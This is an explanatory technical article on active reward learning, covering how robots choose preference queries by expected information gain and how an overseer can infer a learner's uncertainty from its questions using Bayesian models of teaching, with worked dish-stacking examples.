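# Reading an AI learner's uncertainty from the questions it asks

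## How AI systems learn by asking, and why an overseer would read the questions

Active reward learning is a family of methods in which an AI system learns what a person wants by asking them questions. Much of the research concerns robots. For example, a robot arm might show a person two ways of putting away the dishes, then use their choice to adjust its estimate of what they want. Designers use questions because few people can fully describe how they want a task done, and demonstrating it is not always enough. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup across a table. The person keeps the cup upright in every demonstration but passes a laptop at varying distances. From the demonstrations alone, the robot cannot tell whether the laptop is unimportant or the person had too much else to attend to.

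Questions can also inform an overseer, the person who sees them, usually answers them, and wants to know what the system has and has not learned. An overseer who sees the arm ask about carrying height may conclude that it has not yet settled how high to carry the dishes. Whether that conclusion is sound depends on how the AI learner, the system that asks, chooses its questions.

### What the learner is trying to learn

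A reward function is a rule that scores behaviours by how well they match what a person wants. In most of this work it is a weighted sum. The designer first picks some features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour, such as how high the arm carries the dishes or how far from the stack it sets them down. The score of a behaviour is then each feature times its weight, added up:

score = (weight on height × height) + (weight on stacking distance × stacking distance)

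If a person wants the dishes carried low, so that they survive a fall, and placed neatly on the stack, both weights are negative. The learner can measure the features of any movement it might make, but it does not know the weights. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving through Interaction* that the features can be as complex as the designer likes, so a weighted sum is less restrictive than it looks.

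A query is a question that the learner asks a person. The usual kind is a pairwise comparison, in which the learner shows the person two paths and asks which they prefer. People misjudge and change their minds, so the learner treats their answers as noisy. Under the standard model, the probability that the person picks path A over path B is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the score of A minus the score of B. The person is equally likely to pick either path if the scores are equal, and picks A about 88 per cent of the time if its score is higher by 2.

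The learner's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible reward functions, and its uncertainty is how spread out those probabilities are. The learner updates its belief after each answer using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each reward function by the probability that a person with that reward function would have given that answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

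Suppose there are only two candidates, equally likely at the start. In the "low" candidate, the person wants the dishes kept low, with a weight of −1 on height. In the "high" candidate, the person wants them kept high, with a weight of +1. The learner shows path A, one unit above the table, and path B, three units above it. Both paths end with the dishes on the stack. If the person wants the dishes low, A scores 2 higher than B and the person picks it with probability 0.88. If the person wants them high, that probability is 0.12. The person picks A. The learner multiplies each candidate's starting probability by the probability of that choice, which gives 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 for "low" and 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06 for "high". After rescaling, "low" has a probability of 0.88. If the learner asked the same question again and got the same answer, that probability would rise to about 0.98.

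Both paths stack the dishes equally well, so stacking distance cancels out of that calculation, and no answer could have taught the learner anything about stacking. To learn about a feature, a learner has to show options that differ in it, which is why an overseer would read its questions.

### What a question is worth

Before it asks, the learner can compare the available queries. The common measure is expected information gain, which is how much the answer to a query will reduce the learner's uncertainty on average. Uncertainty is measured in bits using Shannon's entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over the candidates' probabilities p. A learner that considers two candidates equally likely has one bit of uncertainty, and a learner that is certain of one candidate has none. To calculate a query's expected information gain, the learner works out how uncertain it would be after each possible answer,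 averages those values weighted by the probability of each answer, and subtracts the average from its current uncertainty.

In the example, the learner starts with one bit of uncertainty. Whichever path the person picks, the learner's belief ends up split 88 to 12, which leaves 0.53 bits, so the query yields 0.47 bits. A person who never made a mistake would have supplied the full bit, the most any two-way answer can supply. If the two paths instead run at heights of 1.9 and 2.1, their scores differ by only 0.2, the person picks the better path 55 per cent of the time, and the query yields 0.007 bits.

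Once the person has picked A, asking the original query again is worth only 0.21 bits, less than half its first value, because less uncertainty is left to remove. This drop matters most to an overseer. A learner that follows this measure will tend to move on from settled matters to open ones, so its choice of question is evidence about its belief.

An unpredictable answer is not necessarily informative. *BED-LLM* (2025), which presents a method for language models to choose questions using the same measure, gives the example of a system that is trying to learn someone's taste in films and could ask about ice cream. The system cannot predict the reply, but the reply would not change its belief about the person's taste in films, so the expected gain is zero. If a learner follows this measure, an overseer who sees one of its questions can therefore infer both that the learner did not know the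 answer and that it expected the answer to bear on what it is trying to learn.

Dennis Lindley proposed the measure in 1956 as a way to choose scientific experiments, as *Optimal experimental design* (2024) recounts. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, applied it to learning preferences from comparisons and found that it needed fewer examples than picking comparisons at random. Robotics first used a slightly different criterion, called volume removal. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had a simulated car choose the comparison that would rule out the largest share of the candidate reward functions. The car learned faster this way than with methods that did not choose their queries.

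*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows that volume removal can favour questions people can't answer. Suppose a robot is learning how fast to move and considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Volume removal cuts the range in half, so the robot asks whether the person would rather it moved at 4.9 or 5.1, a difference nobody can perceive. The paper also proves that a query with two identical options gets the highest possible score under volume removal. The same query gets the lowest possible score under expected information gain, because information gain can also be written as the learner's uncertainty about the coming answer minus the person's uncertainty in giving it. A good query is therefore one whose answer the learner can't predict but the person can give without hesitation.

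Across four simulated tasks, simulated users gave about three wrong answers per run with information gain and between five and six with volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues then put 30 questions, half from each method, to 15 people working with two simulated tasks and to 12 working with a real robot arm. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings, and in the two simulations they preferred the resulting behaviour. The same work included a stopping rule, which gives each question a penalty, such as for the person's time, and ends the questioning when no question is worth its penalty. One of the penalties they tried favoured questions whose options differ mainly in a single feature, because people may find these easier to interpret.

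Some systems choose their questions by rules other than information gain. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, offers volume removal and several others alongside it. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), the robot asks only when the answer is likely to improve what it does by more than a set threshold. An overseer would need to know which rule a robot uses, because a robot using this last one may not ask about a subject it is still unsure of if the uncertainty doesn't matter much to its task.

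Still, information gain remains the usual choice. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) extends it to neural-network reward functions. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, treat it as the standard method and build on it. In their leading example, a robot carrying a mug of coffee has learned from demonstrations to keep away from the laptop but is unsure how close it may come to a person. The robot shows two paths that differ in how close they come to the person.

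### Reading the questions

A bystander who saw those two paths might guess what the robot was unsure of. Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz (2010) made an early case for relying on such inferences in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, arguing that a learner that asks questions is transparent by nature because its questions expose the weak areas of its model. They wanted teachers to be able to judge what a robot had learned, since a teacher who underrates it wastes effort on further lessons and one who overrates it stops too soon.

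Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, turned the idea into a formal proposal, using the example of a robot learning to stack dishes. If the two paths in a question carry the dishes at different heights, the person watching will conclude that the robot is unsure about height. If both paths end with the dishes on the stack, the person will conclude that it has already learned to stack. Over a series of questions, the overseer could track what the robot still has to learn and judge when it is ready for use.

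The first inference is more secure than the second because it follows from the arithmetic. A learner cannot find out about height from two paths at the same height. But a learner that is already sure about stacking loses little expected information by showing one path that stacks the dishes and another that does not. An informative question (one chosen for the largest expected information gain) therefore need not be a revealing question (one chosen to give the overseer the most accurate picture of the learner's belief). A lack of questions is even harder to interpret. In *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of people teaching household robots about their belongings, one participant could answer each question but could not tell whether the robot did not need other information or had overlooked it.

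The overseer is trying to recover the learner's belief, which Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey summarise by the behaviour it would produce if someone put the robot to work now. For each feature, they take the average value the robot would aim for and how far that value would vary across the reward functions it still considers possible. A robot that has mastered stacking but not height might have a stacking distance of 0 with a spread of 0, and a height of 0.5 with a spread of 0.3. An overseer who could work out those four numbers from the questions would know to trust the robot with the stack and keep teaching it about height. The overseer needs both the averages and the spreads to judge whether the robot is ready for use. A small spread shows only that the learner is certain, so the overseer still has to check the average against what the person wants.

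*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) surveys other ways robots can show what they have learned. A robot can play back its learned behaviour, mark its plans on a screen or in an augmented-reality headset, signal its confidence through a vibrating wristband, or state in words what it is unsure about.

Questions differ from most of these because the learner has to ask them anyway, so whatever they convey takes little extra effort to obtain. Psychologists who study teaching usually start from a teacher who knows something and a learner who does not. The teacher picks examples, and the learner interprets them, often drawing strong conclusions by assuming the teacher picked them to be helpful. The Bayesian account of this process is the natural place to look for a theory of reading questions, but the roles are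 reversed, since the learner picks the questions and the overseer interprets them. The overseer usually knows already how the dishes should go, but a question can convey what the learner believes, which the learner knows better than the overseer does.

A closer parallel is what roboticists call machine teaching, where a robot selects behaviour to show people what it has learned. The review describes a self-driving car that plays videos of itself cutting in front of other cars to show that it drives aggressively, and notes that a viewer might conclude instead that the car just likes to change lanes. So a viewer can misread behaviour even when the robot selects it to inform them. A learner that picks questions for its own information gain does not select them to inform the overseer, so an overseer who reads them as a pupil reads a teacher's examples is assuming a purpose they may not have.

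## The Bayesian model of teaching, applied to a learner's questions

*A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) models teaching with two Bayesian rules, one for the teacher and one for the pupil. The conclusions an example supports depend on how the teacher chose it, and the rules quantify the difference. The same calculation applies to an AI learner's questions.

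### Three ways to pick an example

Suppose a pupil is trying to work out what "cat" means, and the teacher uses the objects in a room as examples. Under weak sampling, the teacher picks any object at random and states truthfully whether it is a cat. The choice doesn't depend on the concept, so the pupil can only rule out meanings that the example contradicts. Under strong sampling, the teacher picks at random from the cats only. The probability of picking each one is 1/5 if the concept covers five objects and 1/50 if it covers fifty, so strong sampling favours narrow concepts. A tabby is some evidence that the word means "tabby" rather than "animal", because a teacher with "animal" in mind could have picked many other things.

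Under pedagogical sampling, the teacher picks examples to help the pupil reach the right concept. Two objects may belong to a concept equally well, but one may do more to rule out the alternatives, and a helpful teacher will tend to pick that one. The teacher's rule is

P(d | h) ∝ P(h | d)^α

The left side is the probability that the teacher picks example d to teach concept h. P(h | d) is the probability the pupil gives h after seeing d, and ∝ means "in proportion to". The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favours the best examples. At 0 the teacher picks at random among the true examples, and at very high values always picks the best one. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout, so an example that makes the pupil twice as confident in h is twice as likely to be picked. They point out that always picking the best example is ideal only if the teacher knows exactly how the pupil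 reasons, and that otherwise it is safer to favour the best examples less strongly.

The pupil's rule is Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) P(h)

Here P(h) is the prior, the probability the pupil gave to h beforehand. Unlike in ordinary learning, P(d | h) comes from the teacher's rule instead of random sampling.

In the worked case, the concept is one of six possible segments of a line. An example is a pair of points, each marked as inside or outside the segment, and three of the twelve possible pairs are true of each segment. For one segment, two of the three pairs also fit another segment, so either one leaves the pupil 50 per cent sure. The third pair fits no other segment and leaves the pupil certain. A random teacher would pick each pair a third of the time. A helpful teacher picks pairs in proportion to how sure they leave the pupil, so it picks the unambiguous pair half the time, since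 1 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.5.

### Reasoning about each other

That calculation assumed a pupil who expects random examples. A pupil who knows the teacher is helpful will draw stronger conclusions, the teacher can take this into account, and so on. One way to solve the two rules together is to apply them in turn until the answers stop changing. The result is called a fixed point.

For example, a pupil might consider two concepts equally likely: A, which allows the examples x and y, and B, which allows only y. The pupil then sees y. A teacher who picks at random from the allowed examples would show y half the time for A and every time for B, so the probability of A is now 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3.

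Now let the teacher respond to that pupil. To teach A, the teacher can show x, which would make the pupil certain of A, or y, which would leave A at 1/3. With α = 1 the teacher picks them in the ratio 1 to 1/3, which means x three times out of four. A pupil who expects this finds y less likely under A than before and lowers the probability of A to 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 1/5. Further rounds go the same way:

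| Rounds of reasoning about the other side | Chance that a teacher of A picks y | Pupil's probability of A after seeing y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/7 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/9 |

The odds against A start at 2 to 1 and grow by 2 with every round, so the probability of A falls towards zero. A higher α makes it fall faster. With α = 2, a single round takes it from 1/3 to 1/11. At the fixed point, a teacher of A always shows x, and a pupil who sees y is certain of B. Since y is also true of A, the pupil is certain only because it believes a teacher of A would have shown something better.

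Shafto and colleagues suppose only that people's conclusions may resemble the outcome of this recursion, not that people carry it out in their heads. Other models stop the recursion early. *Pedagogical learning* (Ouyang and Frank, 2017) uses one round, with a plain learner, a teacher who teaches that learner, and a pedagogical learner who expects that teacher. Ouyang and Frank tested the model on rules for strings of text, such as "exactly five digits", using examples that 39 people had written to teach the rules. Given three candidate rules, the pedagogical learner usually gave the right one a higher probability than the plain learner did (0.8 against 0.25 in one setting), though the two gave it equal probability when α was 1. About 6.6 per cent of the examples had the wrong label, and Ouyang and Frank suspect that a teacher's mistakes do more harm to a learner who expects help.

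### Why the starting point matters

The two rules don't specify which examples are true of which concept. Suppose a teacher always showed y for A and x for B, and the pupil expected this. Both rules would hold, and the pupil would always infer the right concept, even though x is false of B. Only the starting distribution, the teacher's assumed probabilities before any mutual reasoning, excludes this solution, because it gives x zero probability under B.

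The problem is worse if both concepts allow both examples. If the pupil and teacher begin by expecting a random choice, the examples stay uninformative no matter how much they reason. If they begin by expecting x for A 60 per cent of the time and y for B 60 per cent of the time, then with α = 1 they stay at 60 per cent. Every such starting point is already a solution. Shafto and colleagues therefore begin from the examples that an unhelpful process would produce. They use weak sampling if the teacher may give examples of what the concept excludes, and strong sampling if not.

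Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, ran into the same problem with neural networks. When they trained a teacher network and a student network together, the student learned rectangles from two points, but the networks had settled on a private code in which the points bore no clear relation to the rectangle. When they first trained the student on random points and then trained the teacher to suit it, the teacher learned to give points near opposite corners, as people do. The random examples had given the student a natural way of interpreting points, as the starting distribution does in the Bayesian model.

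Some differences in the starting point do not affect the limit. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (Wang, Paranamana and Shafto, 2018) works through the same two-concept case from weak sampling. The pupil first gives A a probability of 1/2, because y is true of both concepts, then 1/4, then 1/6, and the limit is again zero. The paper proves that a set of ratios between the starting probabilities determines the limit, and that rescaling any whole concept or whole example leaves these ratios unchanged. However, a reader who stops after one round will get 1/4 or 1/5, depending on the starting point.

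### From examples to questions

To apply the model to an AI learner, let the learner be the sender and the overseer the reader. The overseer wants to know the learner's belief b, has seen it ask a query Q, and can use Bayes' rule:

P(b | Q) ∝ P(Q | b) P(b)

P(b) is how likely the overseer thought it was, before seeing the question, that the learner held belief b. P(Q | b), the learner's choice rule, is the probability that a learner with belief b asks Q. *The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning* (Keurulainen, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) gives this formula for a person who answers a system's questions. The same step works for any behaviour with a known choice rule. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), for example, uses it to infer an agent's goals and beliefs from its movements.

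The numbers from the two-concept case also apply to the robot that puts away dishes. Let A be "the robot is unsure about height and stacking" and B be "the robot is unsure about height only". In state A, the robot can ask question x, about stacking, or question y, about height. In state B, it can ask only y. The overseer considers A and B equally likely, and the robot asks about height.

If the robot picks at random among its doubts, the overseer should give A a probability of 1/3. An overseer who thinks the robot is choosing questions to inform them will give A a lower probability, because a robot that wanted to disclose both doubts would have asked about stacking. A height question would leave the overseer thinking that height was the only problem. After two rounds of this reasoning, the overseer gives A a probability of 1/7, and more rounds lower it further.

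A literal sender acts for its own immediate purpose, while a pedagogic sender acts to inform. A reader is called literal or pedagogic depending on which kind of sender they assume. The robot in this example is literal, and there is a one in three chance that it has not learned to stack the dishes. A literal overseer who leaves it alone with them estimates this risk correctly, but a pedagogic overseer who does the same thinks the risk is one in seven.

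The gap is large because one question is weak evidence. If the robot stayed in state A and kept picking at random, the odds against A would double with each height question, reaching 2 to 1 after the first, 4 to 1 after the second and 8 to 1 after the third. It would take three height questions in a row to justify the confidence that a pedagogic overseer draws from one.

Other choice rules lead to other conclusions from the same question:

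| How a robot with both doubts picks its question | Chance that it asks about height | Probability of A after a height question |
|---|---|---|
| Always height first | 1 | 1/2 |
| At random | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| To inform the overseer (two rounds) | 1/6 | 1/7 |
| Always stacking first | 0 | 0 |

A robot that asks whichever question has the larger expected information gain could belong in the top or bottom row, depending on which doubt is larger and which question would resolve more of it. In the top row, the overseer learns nothing about stacking from the height question.

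Shafto and colleagues point out that watching someone act towards a goal teaches an observer something, but usually less than a demonstration would, because the person acting has no reason to choose the action that best separates the possible explanations. A literal learner's question is an action of this kind, since its goal is to get an answer.

### Choice rules that researchers have assumed

To model how people read a robot's questions, Habibian and colleagues assume that a person remembers the last few questions, treats the robot's belief as constant over them, and expects each question to resemble what the robot has learned. For each feature, the researchers compare the average and spread of the paths in the question with those in the robot's belief, then add up the squared differences to get a distance D. Under their choice rule, the person takes a question's probability to be proportional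 to e^−D, so a question with a larger D seems less likely.

The earlier robot has mastered stacking but aims for a height of 0.5 with a spread of 0.3. If it shows two paths that both reach the stack, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, their averages and spreads match the belief exactly, so D is 0. If one of the paths instead ended one unit away from the stack, the stacking distances would have an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5, D would be 0.5, and the person would consider the question roughly 40 per cent less likely. Seeing it would therefore make them think it more likely that the robot is unsure about stacking. This rule models what people expect, and a robot that maximises information gain does not follow it.

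Keurulainen and colleagues assume a rule closer to what such a robot does, in which the probability of a question rises exponentially with its expected information gain. They simulated a shopping website that tries to find out what price a customer has in mind by offering two cars at a time. The simulated customer tries to infer the website's beliefs from these questions. In one case, the website was 90 per cent sure which of two groups the customer belonged to, buyers of cheap used cars or buyers of luxury cars. After five questions, the customer had inferred a belief that predicted fairly well which other questions would be informative to the website. In the other case, the website was split 60 to 40 between the groups. Even after 20 questions, the customer did not always recover the exact belief, but could tell where the two groups lay and that the website was unsure which one applied.

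The examples also show why a customer might want to know what the website expects. When the website wrongly favours one group, a customer who has noticed this teaches it by comparing the price it expects with the price they want, while a customer who has not noticed compares two prices that are both near the right one. These are single illustrations with a simulated customer who already had the correct choice rule, so they are better evidence of what questions contain than of what people would learn from them.

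The paper's formula for the recovery also has a problem. It scores a belief by how informative the observed questions would be under it, but doesn't correct for how many other questions would have been just as informative. In the dishes example, that correction alone lowers the probability of A from 1/2 to 1/3. A height question is as informative to a robot with both doubts as to a robot with one, so A becomes less likely only because a robot with both doubts could equally have asked about stacking. An overseer who used the formula without the correction would tend to think the learner less certain than it is.

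### What the inference needs

Applying Shafto and colleagues' teaching model requires a set of hypotheses, a set of possible examples, a prior that the teacher and learner share, and a starting distribution for the teacher. An overseer reading a learner's questions needs a counterpart to each of these, and each can be hard to obtain.

The overseer must know the choice rule, at least roughly. The table of choice rules shows that one height question can leave A anywhere between 0 and 1/2, depending on the rule.

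The overseer's hypotheses must include the robot's true state. Suppose that, besides A and B, there is a state C in which the robot is unsure about height and has no stacking feature at all. A robot in state C will never ask about stacking, so its questions look the same as those of a robot that has mastered it. If the overseer considers all three states equally likely and the robot picks at random among the features it is unsure about, a height question leaves A at 0.2 and B and C at 0.4 each. The chance that the robot knows how to stack is then 40 per cent. An overseer who had not thought of C would have put it at 67 per cent.

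The prior matters in the same way, but less. If A's prior probability was really 0.55 and the overseer assumed 0.5, the overseer would arrive at 0.33 instead of the correct 0.38.

A pedagogic reading also requires a sender that wants to inform. Bayes' rule works with any choice rule the overseer can write down, so a literal reading doesn't have this requirement. Keurulainen and colleagues suggest that people could test the sender's purpose by comparing how probable the question is under each kind of choice rule, averaged over the beliefs the learner might have. If the answer is obvious whatever the learner believes, a learner seeking information would be unlikely to ask, so the question is probably rhetorical.

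Ordinary questions are much weaker evidence of which kind of robot is asking. In the dishes example, averaged over A and B, a literal robot, which picks at random, asks about height 75 per cent of the time, and a pedagogic robot at two rounds does so 58 per cent. A height question therefore favours the literal robot by only about 1.3 to 1. An overseer would need to see many questions, or be told by the designer, to know which robot they had.

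### When the overseer can skip the inference

An overseer who knows the learner's prior, its update rule, and all the questions and answers can compute the learner's belief by repeating its calculation. The learner's choice of question then adds no information about that belief. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (Wang, Wang and Shafto, 2020) relies on the same kind of calculation in a model of teaching over many rounds, where the teacher works out the pupil's belief after each example and uses it to pick the next one.

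Reading questions is therefore useful only when the overseer lacks one of these things, which is often the case. The robot may have learned from demonstrations the overseer never saw, or from other people's answers. Its designers may have chosen its features and prior without telling anyone. Even an overseer with all the information may be unable to do the calculation, since a real robot's belief covers a continuous range of weights.

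A learner's question can help an observer infer its unknown prior. The earlier robot began with "low" and "high" equally likely, and one answer in favour of the lower path took "low" to 88 per cent. Had it begun at 90 per cent for "high", the same answer would have taken "low" to only 45 per cent. Someone who saw the answer but did not know the prior could not tell these robots apart, but their next questions might differ. Asking the same height question again would give the first robot an expected 0.21 bits of information and the second 0.47 bits, so asking again is some evidence that the robot wrongly favoured "high" at the start. How much evidence depends, as before, on its choice rule and on what else it could have asked.

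### What the theory proves about mismatched priors

A teacher and a learner will rarely have exactly the same prior. Mathematicians have studied how much this matters in work on cooperative inference, which generalizes the two teaching rules. They write the starting probabilities as a matrix, with a row for each example and a column for each concept. Reasoning about the other party then amounts to rescaling the rows, then the columns, then the rows again.

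Wang and colleagues (2018) prove that this process converges for any starting matrix, provided that every example fits some concept and every concept has some example. When there are as many examples as concepts, the result is also continuous, so a small enough change in the matrix changes the result only slightly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) extend this continuity to the priors in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*. If the two sides' priors and matrices are close enough, their plans for sending and reading will be close too. When every entry in the matrix is above zero, the result changes smoothly, which would let a party who discovers a mismatch correct for it approximately without starting again.

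Continuity alone does not establish how close two matrices must be for their results to be close. The 2018 paper notes that, in general, the change in the result can exceed any fixed multiple of the change in the matrix, and the dishes example illustrates this. So far, the example has assumed that a robot that has mastered stacking never asks about it. If it instead asked one time in a hundred, full mutual reasoning after a height question would leave A at about 9 per cent instead of zero, nine times the size of the change. If it asked one time in ten thousand, A would end at about 1 per cent, a hundred times the change. An overseer who reasons all the way to certainty is therefore relying on the robot never asking about stacking once it has mastered it.

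A sender who strongly favours the best option makes mismatches worse. In the 2019 theory, the setting λ plays the role of α. Suppose there are two beliefs and two questions. The overseer thinks each question fits one of the beliefs slightly better, by 51 to 49, and the learner has the opposite pairing. With λ at 1, the overseer reads the learner correctly half the time, which is no better than guessing. With λ at 100, each side is almost certain of its own pairing, and the overseer is right less than 4 per cent of the time. Simulations by Wang and colleagues show the same pattern in larger matrices. They also show that a mismatch harms readers who stop after one round of reasoning more than readers who continue to the fixed point, so people would be more vulnerable to mismatches if they stop early.

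Wang and colleagues prove in the 2020 paper that, over a series of examples, the pupil's belief converges on the truth if teacher and pupil have the same matrix, up to rescaling, and the teacher knows the pupil's prior. If the teacher has the prior slightly wrong, by less than ε, they conjecture that the pupil will end up right with a probability above 1 − ε/p, where p is the probability that the teacher thinks the pupil gave the truth at the start. With ε = 0.05 and p = 0.25, the pupil would succeed more than 80 per cent of the time. Their simulations with three and four hypotheses fit the conjecture, but they have not proved it.

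All of these results assume that both sides cooperate and differ only in their priors or their matrices. They don't cover a robot that picks its questions for its own information gain, even if its prior matches the overseer's exactly.

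## Theory and simulation: when the most informative question is not the most revealing

To find out how much something matters to a person, a robot has to find out what they would give up for it. Its question therefore has to vary both the thing it is unsure of and something it already understands, and an overseer may conclude that the robot is unsure of both. The following example uses illustrative numbers to show how this happens.

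### Three questions about the dishes

Suppose the robot knows that stacking the dishes is worth 1 point to the person. It also knows that the person wants the dishes carried low, but not how much they care. Carrying them low is worth either 0.5 or 2 points, and the robot considers these equally likely. It therefore has one bit of uncertainty, all of it about how much height matters.

In question A, the robot shows a low path that leaves the dishes unstacked and a high path that stacks them. The high path is worth 1 point, and the low path is worth either 0.5 or 2. A person who never makes mistakes will pick the low path if it is worth 2 and the high path otherwise, so the answer yields the full bit.

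In question B, both paths stack the dishes, but one is low and the other high. The person will pick the low path whether carrying low is worth 0.5 or 2. The robot can predict this, so it learns nothing from the answer.

Real people make mistakes, so the person now answers according to the standard noisy model, with the difference in points multiplied by 5. This person is fairly reliable and, when one path is better by half a point, picks it 92 per cent of the time. Question A now yields about 0.77 bits and question B about 0.04.

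Bıyık and colleagues write the gain as the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty in giving it, which helps to explain the gap. For question A, the robot expects the person to pick the low path 53 per cent of the time, so its uncertainty is almost a full bit, and the person's uncertainty subtracts only 0.22 bits. For question B, the robot expects the low path 96 per cent of the time, so its uncertainty is just 0.23 bits, and the person's uncertainty subtracts 0.19. Question B gives the robot some information only because a person who cares less about height would pick the wrong path slightly more often.

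Question A varies stacking because the robot knows what stacking is worth and can measure height against it. An overseer cannot tell from the question which feature's value the robot already knows. A robot with the opposite doubt would know that carrying low is worth 1 point but be unsure whether stacking is worth 0.5 or 2, and question A would yield 0.77 bits for this robot too. If the overseer considers the two robots equally likely before seeing question A, they will still consider them equally likely afterward, even if they reason perfectly and know exactly how the robots choose their questions.

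Question B would distinguish the two robots. It gives no information to a robot that is unsure only about stacking, because both paths stack the dishes. But a literal robot has no reason to ask B when it could ask A.

Question C is a compromise in which the low path leaves the dishes slightly out of place, earning 0.4 points for stacking instead of none. The two paths differ by 0.6 in stacking and still by the full amount in height. This question yields about 0.41 bits, and an overseer can read it correctly if they and the robot both expect the larger difference to show what the robot is unsure about.

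| Question | Height difference | Stacking difference | Bits if the person makes no mistakes | Bits with mistakes | What an overseer can infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: low and unstacked, or high and stacked | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 | Nothing about which feature is in doubt |
| B: low and stacked, or high and stacked | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | Height is in doubt |
| C: low and slightly out of place, or high and stacked | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.41 | Height is in doubt, if both sides expect the larger difference to mark the doubt |

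The condition on question C is essential. C would yield about 0.44 bits for the robot that is unsure about stacking, slightly more than the 0.41 it yields for the robot that is unsure about height. An overseer who reasoned from information gain alone would therefore take C as very weak evidence that the robot is unsure about stacking, when it is actually unsure about height. The expectation the overseer needs to interpret C correctly must come from a source other than information gain, as the starting distribution does in the model of teaching.

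### When the two kinds of question conflict

In this example, the robot knows the direction of the person's preference but not its strength. If it were unsure of the direction, there would be no conflict. Suppose carrying low is worth either +1 or −1, stacking is still worth 1, and the person makes mistakes at the same rate. Question B then yields 0.94 bits and question A only 0.31. The robot can learn the direction by varying height alone, so the most informative question is also the clearest to the overseer.

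In their 2023 review, Habibian and colleagues describe another case without a conflict. A robot that helps assemble a chair has learned to grasp a leg but does not know where to put it. It shows a person two paths that both reach the leg and then go to different places. The robot learns from the person's answer which place they prefer, and an overseer can see from the paths that grasping is not in doubt.

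The person's mistakes also contribute to the conflict. If the person made none, question C would be as good as question A, since any stacking difference between 0.5 and 2 would separate the two possible values of carrying low. The robot could then keep the stacking difference small without learning less. When the person does make mistakes, the robot learns more from a larger difference. The yield rises from 0.04 bits with no stacking difference to 0.15 at 0.3, 0.41 at 0.6 and 0.77 at 1. It is still rising at 1, so the robot would vary stacking even more if it could.

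A robot could try to avoid the problem by varying one feature at a time. Habibian and colleagues suggest in the 2022 journal version of *Here's What I've Learned* that robots should focus on a single preference when they gather information, because some people in their studies found mixed questions confusing. In the dish example, the best question that varies only height uses two paths 0.4 apart and yields about 0.11 bits, a seventh of what question A yields. Their suggestion could still be right if people make many more mistakes on mixed questions. The standard model leaves this out, because in it a person's reliability depends only on the difference in points.

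### A person who expects questions to resemble behaviour

To build a robot that takes into account what an overseer will think, designers need a model of how overseers interpret its questions. Habibian and colleagues use the model described earlier, in which a person expects the paths in a question to resemble the behaviour the robot has learned.

The person applies this expectation to each of the last k questions, where k is how many they remember:

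P(z | last k questions) ∝ P(z) × P(Q₁ | z) × … × P(Qₖ | z)

Here z is a possible summary of the robot's behaviour, P(z) is the person's prior, and P(Q | z) is the choice rule they assume. The person's answers do not appear in the formula because the person assumes the robot's belief stays fixed over these questions. A real overseer who had just answered three questions about height would probably expect the robot to have learned something about height.

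Because the summary describes behaviour, it can leave out the robot's doubts about what the person values. The robot in the dish example will carry the dishes low and stack them whether carrying low is worth 0.5 or 2, so its summary has no spread in either feature. If an obstacle made that impossible, the robot might have to choose between a low path that leaves the dishes unstacked and a high path that stacks them. It would take the low path if carrying low is worth 2 and the high path if it is worth 0.5. Its behaviour would then vary in both height and stacking, and question A would match its summary exactly. An overseer who concluded from question A that the robot might get either feature wrong would be right about its behaviour, even though the robot knows precisely what stacking is worth. Whether question A misleads overseers therefore depends on whether they want to know how the robot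 will behave or which of the person's values it has yet to learn.

The person in the model compares features and does not reason backwards from the robot's choice rule. Swapping the stacking in question A makes one path low and stacked and the other high and unstacked. The averages and spreads do not change, so the person considers the two questions equally likely whatever the robot believes. But in the dish example, the swapped question yields less than 0.001 bits, because anyone who wants the dishes low and stacked will pick the path that offers both. An overseer who knew that the robot maximised information gain would expect question A and be very surprised by the other.

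Matching features, however, provides the expectation that question C needs. C has a larger spread in height than in stacking, so a person who takes spread as a sign of doubt will lean towards height. Information gain alone would have led them very slightly towards stacking.

### Combining the two aims

A robot that asks revealing questions picks the question that leads the person in the model to give the highest probability to the robot's real belief. Since the person's probabilities add up to one, the best question has to fit that belief well and the alternatives badly. The robot considers how the person will interpret its question, but the person does not know that the robot is choosing questions for their benefit.

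Habibian and colleagues illustrate a purely revealing question with two paths that both stack the dishes. One starts low and rises, and the other starts high and drops. They argue that a person would see the height changing and conclude that the robot is unsure about it, even though the answer would teach the robot nothing, because both paths have the same average height. But their formulas give a different result if the height feature is the average over the path. The two paths then have no spread in height, so the person in the model would conclude that the robot had settled on that average. The earlier pair of paths, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, would correctly show the robot's doubt, and the answer could also teach the robot something about height.

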